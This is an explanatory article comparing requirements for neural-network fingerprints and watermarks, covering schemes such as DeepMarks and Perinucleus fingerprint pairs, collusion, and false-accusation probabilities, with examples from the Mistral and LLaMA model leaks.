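# Uniqueness, scalability and collusion resilience as requirements for neural-network fingerprints, compared with the requirements for watermarks

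## What is a neural-network fingerprint, and how does it differ from a watermark?

A neural-network fingerprint is a hidden mark that the owner of a trained model puts into one copy of it, so that the owner can later identify who received that copy. A watermark is also a hidden mark, but the owner puts the same one into every copy, so it shows only who owns the model. Owners mark their models because training a good network takes a lot of data, computing time and skill, while passing on a finished copy takes almost none.

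Suppose an owner sends the same network to 31 recipients, and one copy appears online. If all 31 copies carry the same watermark, the owner can read it to show that the model is theirs, but can't tell which recipient's copy it is. With fingerprints, the owner hides a different string of bits (a code) in each recipient's copy and keeps a list of all the codes (the codebook). When a copy surfaces, the owner reads its code and looks up the matching recipient in the codebook.

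*DeepMarks* (Chen, Rouhani and colleagues, 2019), a conference paper on such a scheme, makes the same distinction, in that every copy of a model carries the same watermark but a different fingerprint. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) treats fingerprinting as an extension of watermarking. That seems right, since an owner who finds one of their own codes in a suspect model learns both that the model is theirs and whose copy it was.

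### Two real leaks

Something close to the imagined case happened in January 2024. An account named "Miqu Dev" posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and its prompt format matched that of Mistral, a French AI company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. (Quantising means storing the weights with less precision, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.) In the statement as both outlets report it, Mensch does not say whether the mark differed from customer to customer, or whether it led Mistral to this one. The leak is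 therefore decent evidence that at least one company has marked a model it gave to early customers, but it does not show whether tracing works.

In 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within days the full model was online, according to a letter from two US senators published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that an AI researcher, Matthew Di Ferrante, compared the leaked files with the official ones and found them identical. If every approved researcher received those same files, nothing in the weights could identify the leaker.

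Even a fingerprint that works perfectly identifies only the recipient of a copy, who may not be the person who leaked it. In the Mistral case, the recipient was a company and the leaker was one of its employees. A thief might also take the file from an innocent recipient. The issuer usually holds all the copies, so it could also be the source of a leak. *ZK-Trace* (2026), a tracing scheme for organisations that jointly train a model to monitor interference with satellite navigation, cannot distinguish a leak by the issuing server from a leak by the recipient of the same copy.

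### Putting a mark in and reading it back

A neural network computes with a long list of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the network does its task well. Large networks have more weights than the task strictly needs, so many different settings of the weights perform about equally well, and the owner can choose one that also carries a mark. Recipients usually change the weights, either by fine-tuning the network (training it further on their own data) or by pruning it (removing weights that matter little, to save memory and computing time). A useful mark has to survive both, because honest recipients have good reasons to make these changes and someone who wants to remove the mark can make them too.

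One way to steer is to add a term to the training. Training lowers a cost, a number that measures how badly the network does its task. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, replace the ordinary cost E₀(w) with

E(w) = E₀(w) + λE_R(w),

where w stands for the chosen weights, E_R is small when those weights carry the mark, and λ (0.01 in their experiments) sets how hard the second term pulls. The mark is a string of bits b₁, b₂, and so on. To read it, the owner goes through these steps:

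1. Take the weights of one layer and average them over the layer's filters. (Anyone can reorder the filters without changing what the network does, and averaging makes the order irrelevant.)
2. Multiply the resulting list of numbers by a secret matrix X, which gives one sum per bit: Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ for bit j.
3. Write down 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative.

The extra term penalizes the network for every bit that is read incorrectly. It maps each sum to a value yⱼ between 0 and 1 and adds up −[bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)], which is close to zero when yⱼ is close to the intended bit and grows quickly when it is not. Training moves the weights toward values that make both this term and the original loss small.

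In one test, Uchida and colleagues hid 256 bits in one layer of a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes. They averaged the layer's weights down to 576 numbers and used a matrix X of random numbers to spread each bit over all of them. The marked network misclassified 7.97% of the test pictures and an unmarked one 8.04%, so the mark did not measurably reduce accuracy. When they instead tied each bit to a single weight, the error rose slightly, to 8.21%, and the bits were embedded less firmly. The watermark was still complete after they pruned 65% of the parameters. The method doesn't require the same mark in every copy, so an owner who wants fingerprints can keep X and change the bits for each copy.

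The other common way uses the network's behaviour. An owner can train an image classifier to give chosen, unexpected labels to a small, secret "trigger set" of pictures, and later check whether a suspect classifier gives the same labels. The equivalent for language models is a fingerprint pair, which consists of a secret prompt (the key) and the unusual answer (the response) that the marked model has learnt to give. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, fine-tune a model on M such pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) by minimising the sum of −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), which makes each secret answer probable after its prompt. Their prompts are mostly 16 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the answers a single token. One match could be luck, so the owner tries several prompts on the suspect model and counts the matches. To tell recipients apart, the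 owner trains different pairs into each recipient's copy, then tries all the prompts on the suspect model and checks whose answers it gives.

Reading bits out of the weights is white-box checking, which requires access to the suspect model's weights. Secret prompts allow black-box checking, which requires only the model's outputs, for instance through a paid online service. Which check is possible depends on what the leaker does with the copy, and authors disagree about which situation is typical. Chen and colleagues assume white-box access in *DeepMarks* because so many models circulate openly on the Internet, while Lederer and colleagues call that access often unrealistic. *BlackCATT* (2026), a scheme for tracing leaks among parties that train a model together, acknowledges that marks in the weights hold more information and are more reliable, but considers it unlikely that the suspect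 weights will be open to inspection. The Mistral and LLaMA leaks both put the weights online, which slightly favours the white-box view, although a leaker who quietly runs a stolen copy behind a service is much less likely to make the news.

Black-box checking also uses up secret prompts, because a host that sees one can filter it out from then on. Nasery and colleagues assume that, in the worst case, a prompt-response pair is useless after one test.

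The owner of an image-generating model may not need to query the suspect model. In *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) embed a recipient's code in every image that the recipient's copy generates. The owner can then read the code from an image found anywhere, a form of black-box checking known as "box-free".

### What different authors call a fingerprint

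The word "fingerprint" has two meanings in this literature. In work that follows the older practice of marking films and images, a fingerprint is a mark that the owner embeds in the model, with a different mark for each recipient. Another large body of work uses the word for a trait that the model already has. In *Deep Intellectual Property Protection*, a survey of more than 190 contributions, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) define fingerprinting as extracting properties such as a model's decision boundaries (the borders between inputs that it classifies differently) without changing the model. They count anything the owner embeds as watermarking. They note that their survey therefore classifies as watermarking most of the methods that one earlier survey had called fingerprinting.

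*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) uses fingerprints in the trait sense to test whether one language model derives from another. It measures the overall size of each weight matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. These numbers, taken from the first layer to the last, form a profile, and a strong correlation between two models' profiles suggests a shared origin. Across more than 110 pairs of openly available models, this measure and a finer-grained one together distinguished three kinds of pair: models with independent origins, models from the same series, and models built on a common base. The method can expose a supposedly new model as a reworked old one, but it can't distinguish between the 31 recipients, because their copies are identical and so have the same traits.

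Papers on language models have blurred the distinction further by calling inserted prompt-answer pairs fingerprints whether or not the pairs differ between copies. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a secret key that makes a model produce a fixed text, and tests the method on 11 models. The key is meant to prove ownership, so it is a watermark in the media sense. Nasery and colleagues use "fingerprint" both for pairs in a single openly released model and for pairs that differ between hosts. They report 24,576 fingerprints in one model, which is the number of pairs rather than the number of recipients.

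Surveys have tried to settle the terminology, but their definitions conflict. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) notes that "model fingerprinting" once meant only methods that leave the model unchanged, and extends the term to cover inserted marks. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the same trigger-and-response technique is called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another, and returns to reserving "fingerprint" for traits the model already has.

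| Source | Inserted mark, same in every copy | Inserted mark, different for each recipient | Trait the model already has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, *DeepMarks* | watermark | fingerprint | – |
| Sun and colleagues | watermark | watermark | fingerprint |
| Xu and colleagues | invasive fingerprint | invasive fingerprint | intrinsic fingerprint |
| Liu and colleagues | watermark | watermark | fingerprint |
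| Nasery and colleagues | fingerprint | fingerprint | – |

"Watermark" also has two meanings. Many people know it as the statistical pattern in generated text that shows which model wrote it. Xu and colleagues call that text watermarking and distinguish it from model watermarking by its purpose, which is to trace the text rather than protect the model.

From here on, "fingerprint" means a mark that the owner inserts and that is different for each recipient. A mark that is the same in every copy is a watermark, even if its inventors call it something else.

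### Where the idea came from

Marking copies individually is older than marking neural networks. Lederer and colleagues mention fingerprints in images, audio, video and relational databases, and Chen and colleagues add integrated-circuit designs. In 2017, Uchida and colleagues published what they believed to be the first attempt to watermark a neural network. They also suggested that an owner could fine-tune a separate mark into each copy to identify the people who had received the model. However, the string they embedded in their experiments consisted entirely of ones, so they never tested whether an owner could tell two copies apart.

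The first version of *DeepMarks* (Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar, 2018) took up that use and presented the first per-recipient scheme for neural networks, designed both to claim ownership and to trace misuse to a particular recipient. According to the 2019 version, putting a different watermark of the 2017 kind into each copy would not have been enough, because Chen and colleagues found that several recipients could combine their copies into a model that was about as accurate as the original and carried no mark.

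## Which requirements do the two share, and which do fingerprints add?

Chen and colleagues published a list of requirements for fingerprints with the first version of *DeepMarks* in 2018. Fingerprints share seven of them with watermarks: fidelity, efficiency, security, capacity, reliability, integrity and robustness. Uniqueness, scalability and collusion resilience apply only to fingerprints. Their summary table also includes an eleventh requirement, generality, which they put in neither group. The table below gives the meaning of each requirement for watermarks and fingerprints, and what researchers usually measure.

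| Requirement | For a watermark | For a fingerprint | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The marked model works as well as the unmarked one | Every recipient's copy works as well as the unmarked model | Accuracy with and without the mark |
| Robustness | The mark survives fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting | The code survives well enough to point to the right recipient | Share of bits misread, or of fingerprint pairs forgotten, after each change |
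| Security | Outsiders cannot detect the mark | Recipients cannot detect the mark in their own copies | Distribution of the weights with and without the mark |
| Efficiency | Marking the model once costs little | Marking costs little even when repeated for each recipient | Extra time, compared with training or running the model |
| Capacity | There is room for a long message | There is room for enough different codes | Number of bits the owner can embed and read back without error |
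| Reliability | The owner finds the mark when it is there | The owner finds the recipient whose copy leaked | Rate of missed detections |
| Integrity | The owner does not claim someone else's model | The owner does not accuse an innocent recipient | Rate of false positives |
| Generality | The method works on various networks and datasets | The same | Results on several networks and datasets |
| Uniqueness | Does not apply, as all copies carry one mark | No two recipients have the same code | Whether the code read from a copy matches exactly one entry in the codebook |
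| Scalability | Does not apply | The scheme serves many recipients | Number of recipients, in total or per bit of code |
| Collusion resilience | Does not apply | The owner can still trace recipients who combine their copies | Shares of colluders found and of innocent recipients accused, by size of coalition |

Chen and colleagues did not fully separate the three added requirements from the rest. Their table has no row for collusion resilience, which they include under robustness. Their 2019 version defines scalability using the number of recipients divided by the number of bits in a code, a ratio they reported under efficiency in 2018. It also drops capacity without comment, perhaps because capacity seemed redundant once they were counting recipients per bit.

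### What the lists for watermarks contain

In 2017, Uchida and colleagues listed five requirements for watermarks in neural networks: fidelity, robustness, capacity, security and efficiency. These are almost the same as the requirements for image watermarks, but fidelity and robustness needed new definitions. A watermarked image has to look as good as before, but the appearance of a network's weights doesn't matter as long as the network does its task. Robustness for a network means that the watermark survives fine-tuning and model compression, rather than the cropping and lossy compression that an image watermark has to survive.

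*DeepSigns* (Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018) added reliability, integrity and generalizability, bringing the total to eight. The same three researchers wrote the first version of *DeepMarks*, whose list is roughly the *DeepSigns* list plus the requirements for fingerprints. Generalizability has a different meaning in each paper. In *DeepSigns*, it means that the method works with both white-box and black-box checking, because the owner can't know in advance how someone will misuse the model. *DeepMarks* uses only white-box checking, and its "generality" means that the method works on various networks and datasets.

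A more formal list comes from Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*. They divide a watermarking scheme into three algorithms. The first generates a secret marking key and a public verification key, the second puts the mark into a model, and the third checks a suspect model and returns 1 (marked) or 0 (not marked). They then define five properties:

- **Correctness:** the check always returns 1 for a model that the owner marked properly.
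- **Functionality-preserving:** the marked model is about as accurate as the unmarked one.
- **Non-trivial ownership:** an attacker cannot prepare a pair of keys in advance and use it to claim models they have never seen.
- **Unremovability:** an attacker who receives the marked model and the verification key cannot produce a model that is about as accurate and for which the check returns 0.
- **Unforgeability:** an attacker who knows the verification key but not the marking key cannot convince a third party that they own the model.

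In the last three, "cannot" means that every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has only a negligible chance of success.

Under these definitions, a watermark check returns a single bit, which can show whether a model is the owner's but can't identify the recipient. The attacker in the definition of unremovability starts with only one marked model. This is enough for a watermark, since all copies are the same and a second one would give the attacker no new information. Fingerprinted copies differ, so a second copy does help the attacker, and a scheme could satisfy this definition and still fail against two recipients who cooperate.

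The *DeepMarks* list has no requirement like unforgeability. Its security requirement covers only whether outsiders can detect the mark. But an owner who accuses a recipient will probably have to convince a court or other third party, and the recipient can reply that the owner, who knows every code, made the incriminating copy.

*A survey of Deep Neural Network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) lists the five requirements from 2017 plus integrity and generality. It shows fidelity, robustness and capacity as the corners of a triangle, because capacity conflicts with the other two. For example, an owner can make a mark more robust by spreading each bit over more weights or by adding error-correcting bits, but both leave less room for the message.

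Li and colleagues also distinguish zero-bit watermarks, which are either present or absent, from multi-bit watermarks, which carry a message of N bits. A detector for a multi-bit watermark can give 2ᴺ + 1 answers, one for each possible message and one for "no mark". They name fingerprinting as a use of multi-bit watermarks and describe *DeepMarks* as an example, but none of the requirements they list concerns recipients.

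More recent lists of requirements for watermarks are much the same. *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Learning Models* (Abduljabbar and Younis, 2026) lists the eight from *DeepSigns*, using generality in its broader sense. Uniqueness, scalability and collusion resilience are still missing, which is reasonable for watermarks.

It matters more in the work of MPAI (Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence), a standards body. Its 2026 technical specification on neural-network watermarking describes separate procedures for watermarking and fingerprinting. The properties for watermarking are imperceptibility (another name for fidelity), robustness and computational cost. Those for fingerprinting are unicity, robustness and search efficiency.

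Unicity differs from uniqueness. MPAI uses "fingerprint" for a trait that the model already has, so unicity is about telling models apart, not recipients. The specification evaluates these methods only for robustness and computational cost, and does not test unicity.

MPAI considers marks that identify recipients, but classes them as watermarks. In a separate document on use cases, MPAI describes an owner who puts a customer's identifier into the mark, and a customer who adds another identifier for each end user. The tests in that document would produce copies suitable for testing fingerprints. The developer of a marking method puts D different messages into each of M networks, giving M × D marked copies. A tester then modifies each copy separately, for instance by pruning it, fine-tuning it or adding further marks, and counts how many symbols of the message are read incorrectly. The tester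 never combines two copies or checks whether a misread identifier belongs to another customer.

### A list for language models

For language models that carry fingerprint pairs, Nasery and colleagues propose six criteria: uniqueness, in-distribution keys, harmlessness, persistence, collusion resistance and scalability. Harmlessness and persistence are new names for two watermark requirements, fidelity and robustness to further fine-tuning. Collusion resistance means that someone with several marked versions of the model cannot avoid identification.

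"In-distribution keys" means that the secret prompts look like ordinary questions from users. Otherwise, a company that hosts a stolen copy could recognise the owner's test prompts and refuse to answer them. This requirement is a kind of security that applies only to black-box checking.

The other two requirements, uniqueness and scalability, have the same names as in *DeepMarks* but different meanings. Nasery and colleagues call a fingerprint unique if a model without it is unlikely to give the secret response. This requirement, which *DeepSigns* calls integrity, distinguishes marked models from unmarked ones but not one recipient's model from another's. They call a scheme scalable if the owner can add many fingerprint pairs to a model without making it perform worse.

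They give several reasons for wanting many pairs. With more pairs, the owner can reduce both false and missed identifications. The owner needs spares to replace pairs that a test has exposed. An owner who supplies several hosts needs different pairs for each, and still more to deal with hosts who collude. The first two reasons also apply to a single openly released model, where there are no recipients to tell apart.

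Nasery and colleagues write that nobody had addressed scalability before them, although *DeepMarks* had listed it as a requirement seven years earlier. Their claim makes more sense given that scalability in *DeepMarks* refers to the number of recipients, while they use it for the number of key-response pairs.

### How the shared requirements change

Integrity changes the most between watermarks and fingerprints. In *DeepSigns*, a false positive occurs when an owner tests a model that someone else built and wrongly claims it as their own. An owner who uses fingerprints can make that mistake too, but can also correctly identify a model as their own and then blame the wrong recipient for leaking it. Chen and colleagues define integrity by this second mistake, as a low probability of accusing an innocent recipient. Tests on unmarked models can't reveal it, because it occurs only when the suspect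 model carries one of the owner's codes. The risk also depends on the number of recipients, since each additional code is another one that a damaged code might resemble.

Robustness is also a stricter requirement for fingerprints, for a related reason. According to Lederer and colleagues, an owner usually proves ownership by comparing the extracted string with the original and accepting it if the share of wrong bits is below a threshold. But the 2019 version of *DeepMarks*, by Chen and colleagues, counts an identification as successful only if the extracted code matches exactly one entry in the codebook without any errors.

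They tested this by writing a second fingerprint over the first. They read every code correctly when the second fingerprint went into a different layer of the network. When it went into the same layer, they misread an average of 6% of the bits in a network that recognises handwritten digits and 1% in one that classifies small colour images. They count these errors as failures to identify the recipient, although a string that is 94% correct could still be good evidence of ownership. The owner could choose the closest code instead of requiring an exact match, but would then be more likely to accuse the wrong recipient.

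Capacity also means different things for the two. For a watermark, it is the length of the message. Li and colleagues report that, with the method of Uchida and colleagues on a layer with 576 averaged weights, the owner could embed 1,024 bits and read them all back correctly, but about 28% were wrong with 2,048 bits. For a fingerprint, length matters because it limits the number of different codes. A code of v bits allows at most 2ᵛ of them, so 31 bits would be enough for more than two billion recipients.

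The main *DeepMarks* codebook uses 31 bits and serves 31 recipients. Chen and colleagues leave almost all the possible strings unused so that they can trace coalitions of up to five recipients. A network's capacity therefore sets only an upper limit on the number of recipients, and the practical number may be far lower.

Efficiency is harder to achieve with fingerprints than with watermarks because the owner has to mark each recipient's copy separately. Rouhani and colleagues describe watermarking as a one-time task that the owner completes before distributing the model. In the 2019 fingerprinting experiments, marking one copy took about 2.6% of the original training time for the picture classifier and 5.2% for the digit recogniser. Chen and colleagues call this negligible, which is fair for one copy, but marking copies for all 31 recipients would take about 79% and 162% of the original training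 time, respectively.

### Are the three additions really new?

There is a decent case that uniqueness, scalability and collusion resilience are not new requirements. Uniqueness could be integrity applied to recipients, scalability could be capacity plus efficiency, and collusion resilience could be robustness against a better-equipped attacker. The literature gives some support to each of these readings. Lederer and colleagues found "uniqueness" used as another name for integrity when they collected the terms that different papers use for the same requirement. Rouhani and colleagues include in their definition of integrity that the owner should be able to identify the marked model "uniquely". Chen and colleagues themselves put collusion under robustness.

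The objection is mostly right about uniqueness. If two recipients had the same code and one of them leaked a copy, the owner would have to accuse both, one of whom is innocent, or accuse neither and miss the leaker. So any scheme that satisfies integrity and reliability as *DeepMarks* defines them must have unique codes. But this follows only if integrity includes not accusing innocent recipients. Under the *DeepSigns* definition, an ordinary watermark can have perfect integrity even though every copy carries the same mark. Naming uniqueness as a separate requirement is useful mainly because it prevents confusion between these two meanings of integrity.

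Whether watermarks and fingerprints share the scalability requirement depends on how it is defined. Rouhani and colleagues define capacity as room for a large amount of information "while satisfying other requirements", such as fidelity. Nasery and colleagues use "scalability" to mean something very similar, so in their sense it is largely an old requirement applied to fingerprint pairs. Scalability in the sense of how many recipients a scheme can serve is a different requirement. An owner who knows that a network can hold 31 bits, and how much work it takes to mark one copy, still doesn't know whether the scheme can serve 31 recipients or two billion, because that also depends on how large a coalition the owner wants to be able to trace.

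Of the three requirements, collusion resilience most deserves its own name. It can be called robustness if the list of attacks includes collusion. But colluders, unlike other attackers, have a second copy with a different mark, and fine-tuning or pruning a single copy can't imitate that. Good results against ordinary modifications may therefore be poor evidence of collusion resilience. For example, the watermark of Uchida and colleagues withstood heavy pruning, but separate marks of the same kind failed in the collusion test by Chen and colleagues.

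The goal also differs. A mark is robust if the owner can still read it after an attack. When several recipients average their copies, the owner has to work out which codes went into the mixture, and a scheme can do this well even if the result contains no recipient's code in full.

Lederer and colleagues say that fingerprints must meet only two requirements beyond those for watermarks, uniqueness and scalability, although they mention that *DeepMarks* can identify recipients who work together. They also suggest that owners could turn several existing watermarks into fingerprints by giving each recipient a different mark, and their first example is the watermark of Uchida and colleagues. An owner who used that watermark this way would meet both added requirements but could still be vulnerable to collusion, because the same kind of scheme had already failed against three colluders.

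## What does it take for a fingerprint to identify one recipient?

A researcher who calls a fingerprint unique may mean any of three things. The first is that the owner never gave two recipients the same code. The second, which is stronger, is that the owner can still tell the codes apart after fine-tuning, compression or an attack has flipped some of their bits. The third is that someone else's unmarked model will not appear to match any recipient's code. An owner who wants to accuse someone needs all three to be true, and each requires different evidence.

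### From different codes to readable codes

In the 2018 version of *DeepMarks*, Chen and colleagues give only one argument for uniqueness: no column of their codebook repeats, so no two recipients have the same code. This is true, but distinct codes are easy to produce. If an owner gives 10,000 recipients random 48-bit codes without checking for repeats, the chance of even one repeat is about 1 in 5.6 million.

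Chen and colleagues give an example with seven recipients, in which the first recipient's code is 0010111. Their test requires an exact match, so if one bit flips, the string matches no recipient's code. The owner could still pick the closest code, because any two codes in this codebook differ in four places and a string with one error is still closest to the right one. Two errors can leave the string equally close to two recipients' codes.

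The codebook for 31 recipients can tolerate more wrong bits. Each code contains six zeros, and any two codes share exactly one of them, so they differ in ten of the 31 places. The closest code is therefore always the right one if no more than four bits are wrong. In the overwriting test by Chen and colleagues on the digit recogniser, about two of the 31 bits were wrong on average, so picking the closest code would probably have identified the right recipient in many of the cases they counted as failures.

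This tolerance makes accidental matches more likely. A random 31-bit string equals one of the codes about once in 69 million tries, but it comes within four bits of one about once in 1,900. Chen and colleagues may also have required an exact match because, in their scheme, a string that equals no single code can be a sign of collusion.

### Asking about one recipient, or about all of them

Fei and colleagues build some tolerance into the decision itself. They read a string m of d bits from an image and compare it with the code m⁽ⁱ⁾ of recipient i. The bit accuracy is the share of places where the two agree:

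Acc(m, m⁽ⁱ⁾) = (number of places j where mⱼ = mⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) / d.

A match counts if the bit accuracy is above a threshold τ. The owner can use this rule to answer two different questions.

In claim-based verification, the owner checks whether a model is a particular recipient's copy, such as recipient 7's. The owner compares the string only with recipient 7's code and accepts the claim if the accuracy is above τ. The owner can wrongly accept the claim if the model is unmarked or is another recipient's copy.

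In identification with rejection, the owner asks whether the image came from one of their recipients and, if so, which one. They compare the string with every code on the list. If no code matches with an accuracy above τ, they conclude that the image came from somewhere else. Otherwise they name the recipient whose code matches with the highest accuracy.

Identification can go wrong in three ways. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), which describes a similar scheme for image generators, calls them false positives (flagging an unmarked image), false negatives (missing a marked one) and false accusations (flagging a marked image but naming the wrong recipient). The false positive rate that Fei and colleagues report for identification covers only unmarked images. Wrong names instead lower a separate measure, the correct identification rate, which is the share of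 marked images that pass the threshold and match the right recipient better than anyone else.

### How many bits have to match?

Fei and colleagues use 48-bit random codes and set τ to 0.85, which means that at least 41 bits must match. Suppose an image comes from an unrelated model, and the bits that the owner reads from it behave like independent flips of a fair coin. The probability that it passes as the work of one given recipient is then

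p = [C(48,41) + C(48,42) + … + C(48,48)] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷,

where C(48,j) is the number of ways to choose which j bits match. That is about 3.1 in 10 million. With N recipients on the list, the image has N chances to match, and the probability that it passes for at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly Np. For 10,000 recipients this is about 0.3%.

The same formula gives the probability that two random codes agree in 41 or more places. There are about 50 million pairs among 10,000 codes, so around 16 pairs will agree this closely.

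| Matching bits required | Errors tolerated | Chance that an unrelated image passes for one given recipient | Chance that it passes for at least one of 10,000 | Expected pairs among 10,000 random codes that agree this far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10 | 3.1 in 100,000 | 27% | about 1,500 |
| 41 | 7 | 3.1 in 10 million | 0.3% | about 16 |
| 44 | 4 | 7.6 in 10 billion | 7.6 in a million | 0.04 |
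| 48 | 0 | 1 in 280 trillion | 1 in 28 billion | 0.0000002 |

Those 16 pairs matter more for verification than for identification. Suppose the codes of recipients A and B agree in 41 places, and A leaks a copy. Even if the owner reads A's code perfectly, a test for B's code comes back positive. An owner who compares the whole list finds 48 matches for A and 41 for B, and names A. So the owner has to take the best match rather than any match, and should be wary of checking only the recipient they already suspect.

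While making the codebook, the owner can easily avoid most of this trouble by redrawing any code that agrees with an earlier one in 41 or more places, which would affect about 16 of the 10,000. Fei and colleagues note that an owner who knows the maximum number of recipients could do better with a designed set of codes, but they leave this for other work.

Whether 0.3% is acceptable depends on how the owner finds suspects. It may be fine for one image that already looks suspicious, but an owner who scans a million unrelated images from the web would wrongly match about 3,000 of them to a recipient. Fernandez and colleagues therefore raise the threshold as the number of recipients grows. To keep the overall false positive rate at one in a million, they require 41 matching bits for one recipient and 44 for 1,000. By the same formula, 10,000 recipients would need 45, which allows only three errors.

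That is enough for clean images. Fei and colleagues read about 99.6% of the 48 bits correctly on one standard set of captions, an average of 0.2 wrong bits per image. Cropping lowered the accuracy to about 90.5%, or four to five wrong bits per image. A typical cropped image would still pass a threshold of 41 matching bits but would fail a threshold of 45.

In their verification test, Fei and colleagues made 1,024,000 comparisons that should have failed and 32,000 that should have succeeded. At the threshold of 41, they made no mistakes of either kind. This is encouraging, but the formula predicts only about 0.3 false matches in that many comparisons, so a test of this size can't confirm that the rate is as low as 3.1 in 10 million. (They also report near-perfect identification among 10,000 recipients.)

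### Are the bits really like coin flips?

These calculations depend on the bits from unrelated images being fair and independent, which a neural network doesn't guarantee. Fernandez and colleagues found that the bits were at first neither fair nor independent, and one bit was 1 for about 95% of the images. They corrected this by adding a linear step at the end of the network that reads the code. This step shifts and mixes the network's outputs so that they average zero and are uncorrelated on ordinary images. Afterwards the most biased bit was 1 in 68% of cases, compared with 52% for the most biased bit in a simulation of fair coins.

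Fernandez and colleagues tested the false positive formula by reading codes from 1.4 million ordinary photographs and comparing them with ten random 48-bit codes. Although the bits were still not quite equally likely to be 0 or 1, the measured and predicted rates were almost the same, except that below one in a million the measured rate was slightly lower.

We would expect this agreement if the owner draws the codes at random, because each bit of a code then has an even chance of matching the string read from an unrelated image, whatever that string is. The formula is therefore exact when averaged over all the codes the owner might have drawn, even if the reader is badly biased.

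The risk of false accusation may not be spread evenly across recipients. If the reader returns nearly the same string for every unmarked image, a recipient whose code happens to resemble that string will be accused often, and the others almost never. Fernandez and colleagues averaged their results over the ten codes, which showed that the average rate is right but not that every recipient faces the same risk. An owner could test this by running a large set of unmarked images through the reader and replacing any code that matches too often.

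### When the mark is a secret answer

Language models that carry fingerprint pairs have no bit string to compare, so uniqueness, as Nasery and colleagues define it, depends on choosing secret answers that unmarked models rarely give. Ordinary questions with sensible answers are unsuitable because unrelated models share public knowledge and may answer them identically, as *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out.

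If a fingerprint pairs a prompt with a random answer, other models are unlikely to give the same answer. In one example from Nasery and colleagues, the prompt is a sentence about proteins and the answer is one about Le Corbusier's architecture. But teaching a model many such pairs makes it worse at other tasks. Nasery and colleagues think this is because the model has to change a lot to give such an answer a high probability after an ordinary prompt.

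Their compromise is Perinucleus sampling, which picks an answer that is unusual but still sensible. It has two settings, a threshold t and a width k:

1. Give the unmarked model the secret prompt and list all possible next tokens, from the most to the least probable.
2. Go down the list, adding up the probabilities, until the total reaches t. The tokens so far are the "nucleus".
3. Take the next k tokens, just outside the nucleus, and pick one of them at random. This is the secret answer.

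For example, after "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role", the obvious next word is "in", but the secret answer begins with "as". Nasery and colleagues mostly use t = 0.8 and k = 3. At t = 0.8, the tokens outside the nucleus have at most 20% of the probability in total. The unmarked model gave the secret answer an average probability of 1.4%.

They measured how much the fingerprints reduced model quality by training 1,024 pairs into Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and averaging its scores on six standard tests. With ordinary English prompts, the model scored 43.5 when the answers were random and 58.0 when they were Perinucleus answers. Extra steps to keep the model close to its original weights and behaviour raised the scores to 55.8 and 61.1, respectively. The score stayed fairly flat as they raised t, then dropped sharply above 0.9. It also stayed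 flat for widths up to about 10, then fell as the answers became more like random ones.

A wider choice makes false matches less likely. Suppose the owner keeps the random pick secret. Whatever another model answers, the owner has picked that same token with a probability of at most 1/k. If the owner tries M pairs and claims the model when at least m of them match, Nasery and colleagues show that the false positive rate (FPR) satisfies

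FPR ≤ exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²).

The expected number of chance matches is at most M/k, and the bound shrinks quickly as m rises above M/k. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely a sum of independent random variables is to be far from its average.

With k = 3 and ten matches out of ten, the bound is exp(−8.9), or about 1.4 in 10,000. The direct calculation is simpler here and gives a tighter figure of (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 in 100,000.

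If fine-tuning has erased two of the pairs and the owner accepts eight matches out of ten, the direct figure rises to 0.34%. Using more pairs solves this problem. At 80 matches out of 100, the bound is around 1 in 10¹⁹, and a language model can hold far more than 100 pairs.

Real unmarked models give the secret answers less often than the bound suggests, since it assumes that the other model always answers with one of the k candidates. Nasery and colleagues tested the method on 14 public unmarked models from several families and on six marked models, some of which they had fine-tuned further. Most of the unmarked models gave most of the secret answers a probability below 10%. Ten pairs were enough to separate marked from unmarked models well, but testing with a single pair missed some of the fine-tuned marked models.

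This test provides little evidence about whether two recipients could be confused, because none of the 14 models was another recipient's copy. Still, an unmarked model that always gives its most probable token can never give the secret answer, because that token is always inside the nucleus and the secret answer is outside it. Another recipient's copy is the same model with different pairs trained in, so it should rarely give the answer either. That may not hold when a model has learnt thousands of unusual answers, but it would be easy to test by trying each recipient's prompts on everyone else's copies.

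### Could the owner have made up the match?

These probabilities assume that the owner chose the codes or pairs before looking at the suspect model. Otherwise a match is very weak evidence. Anyone can ask a competitor's model ten strange questions, write down the answers and present them as ten secret pairs. The model will match all ten, but the bound above doesn't apply because the claimant didn't choose the pairs at random.

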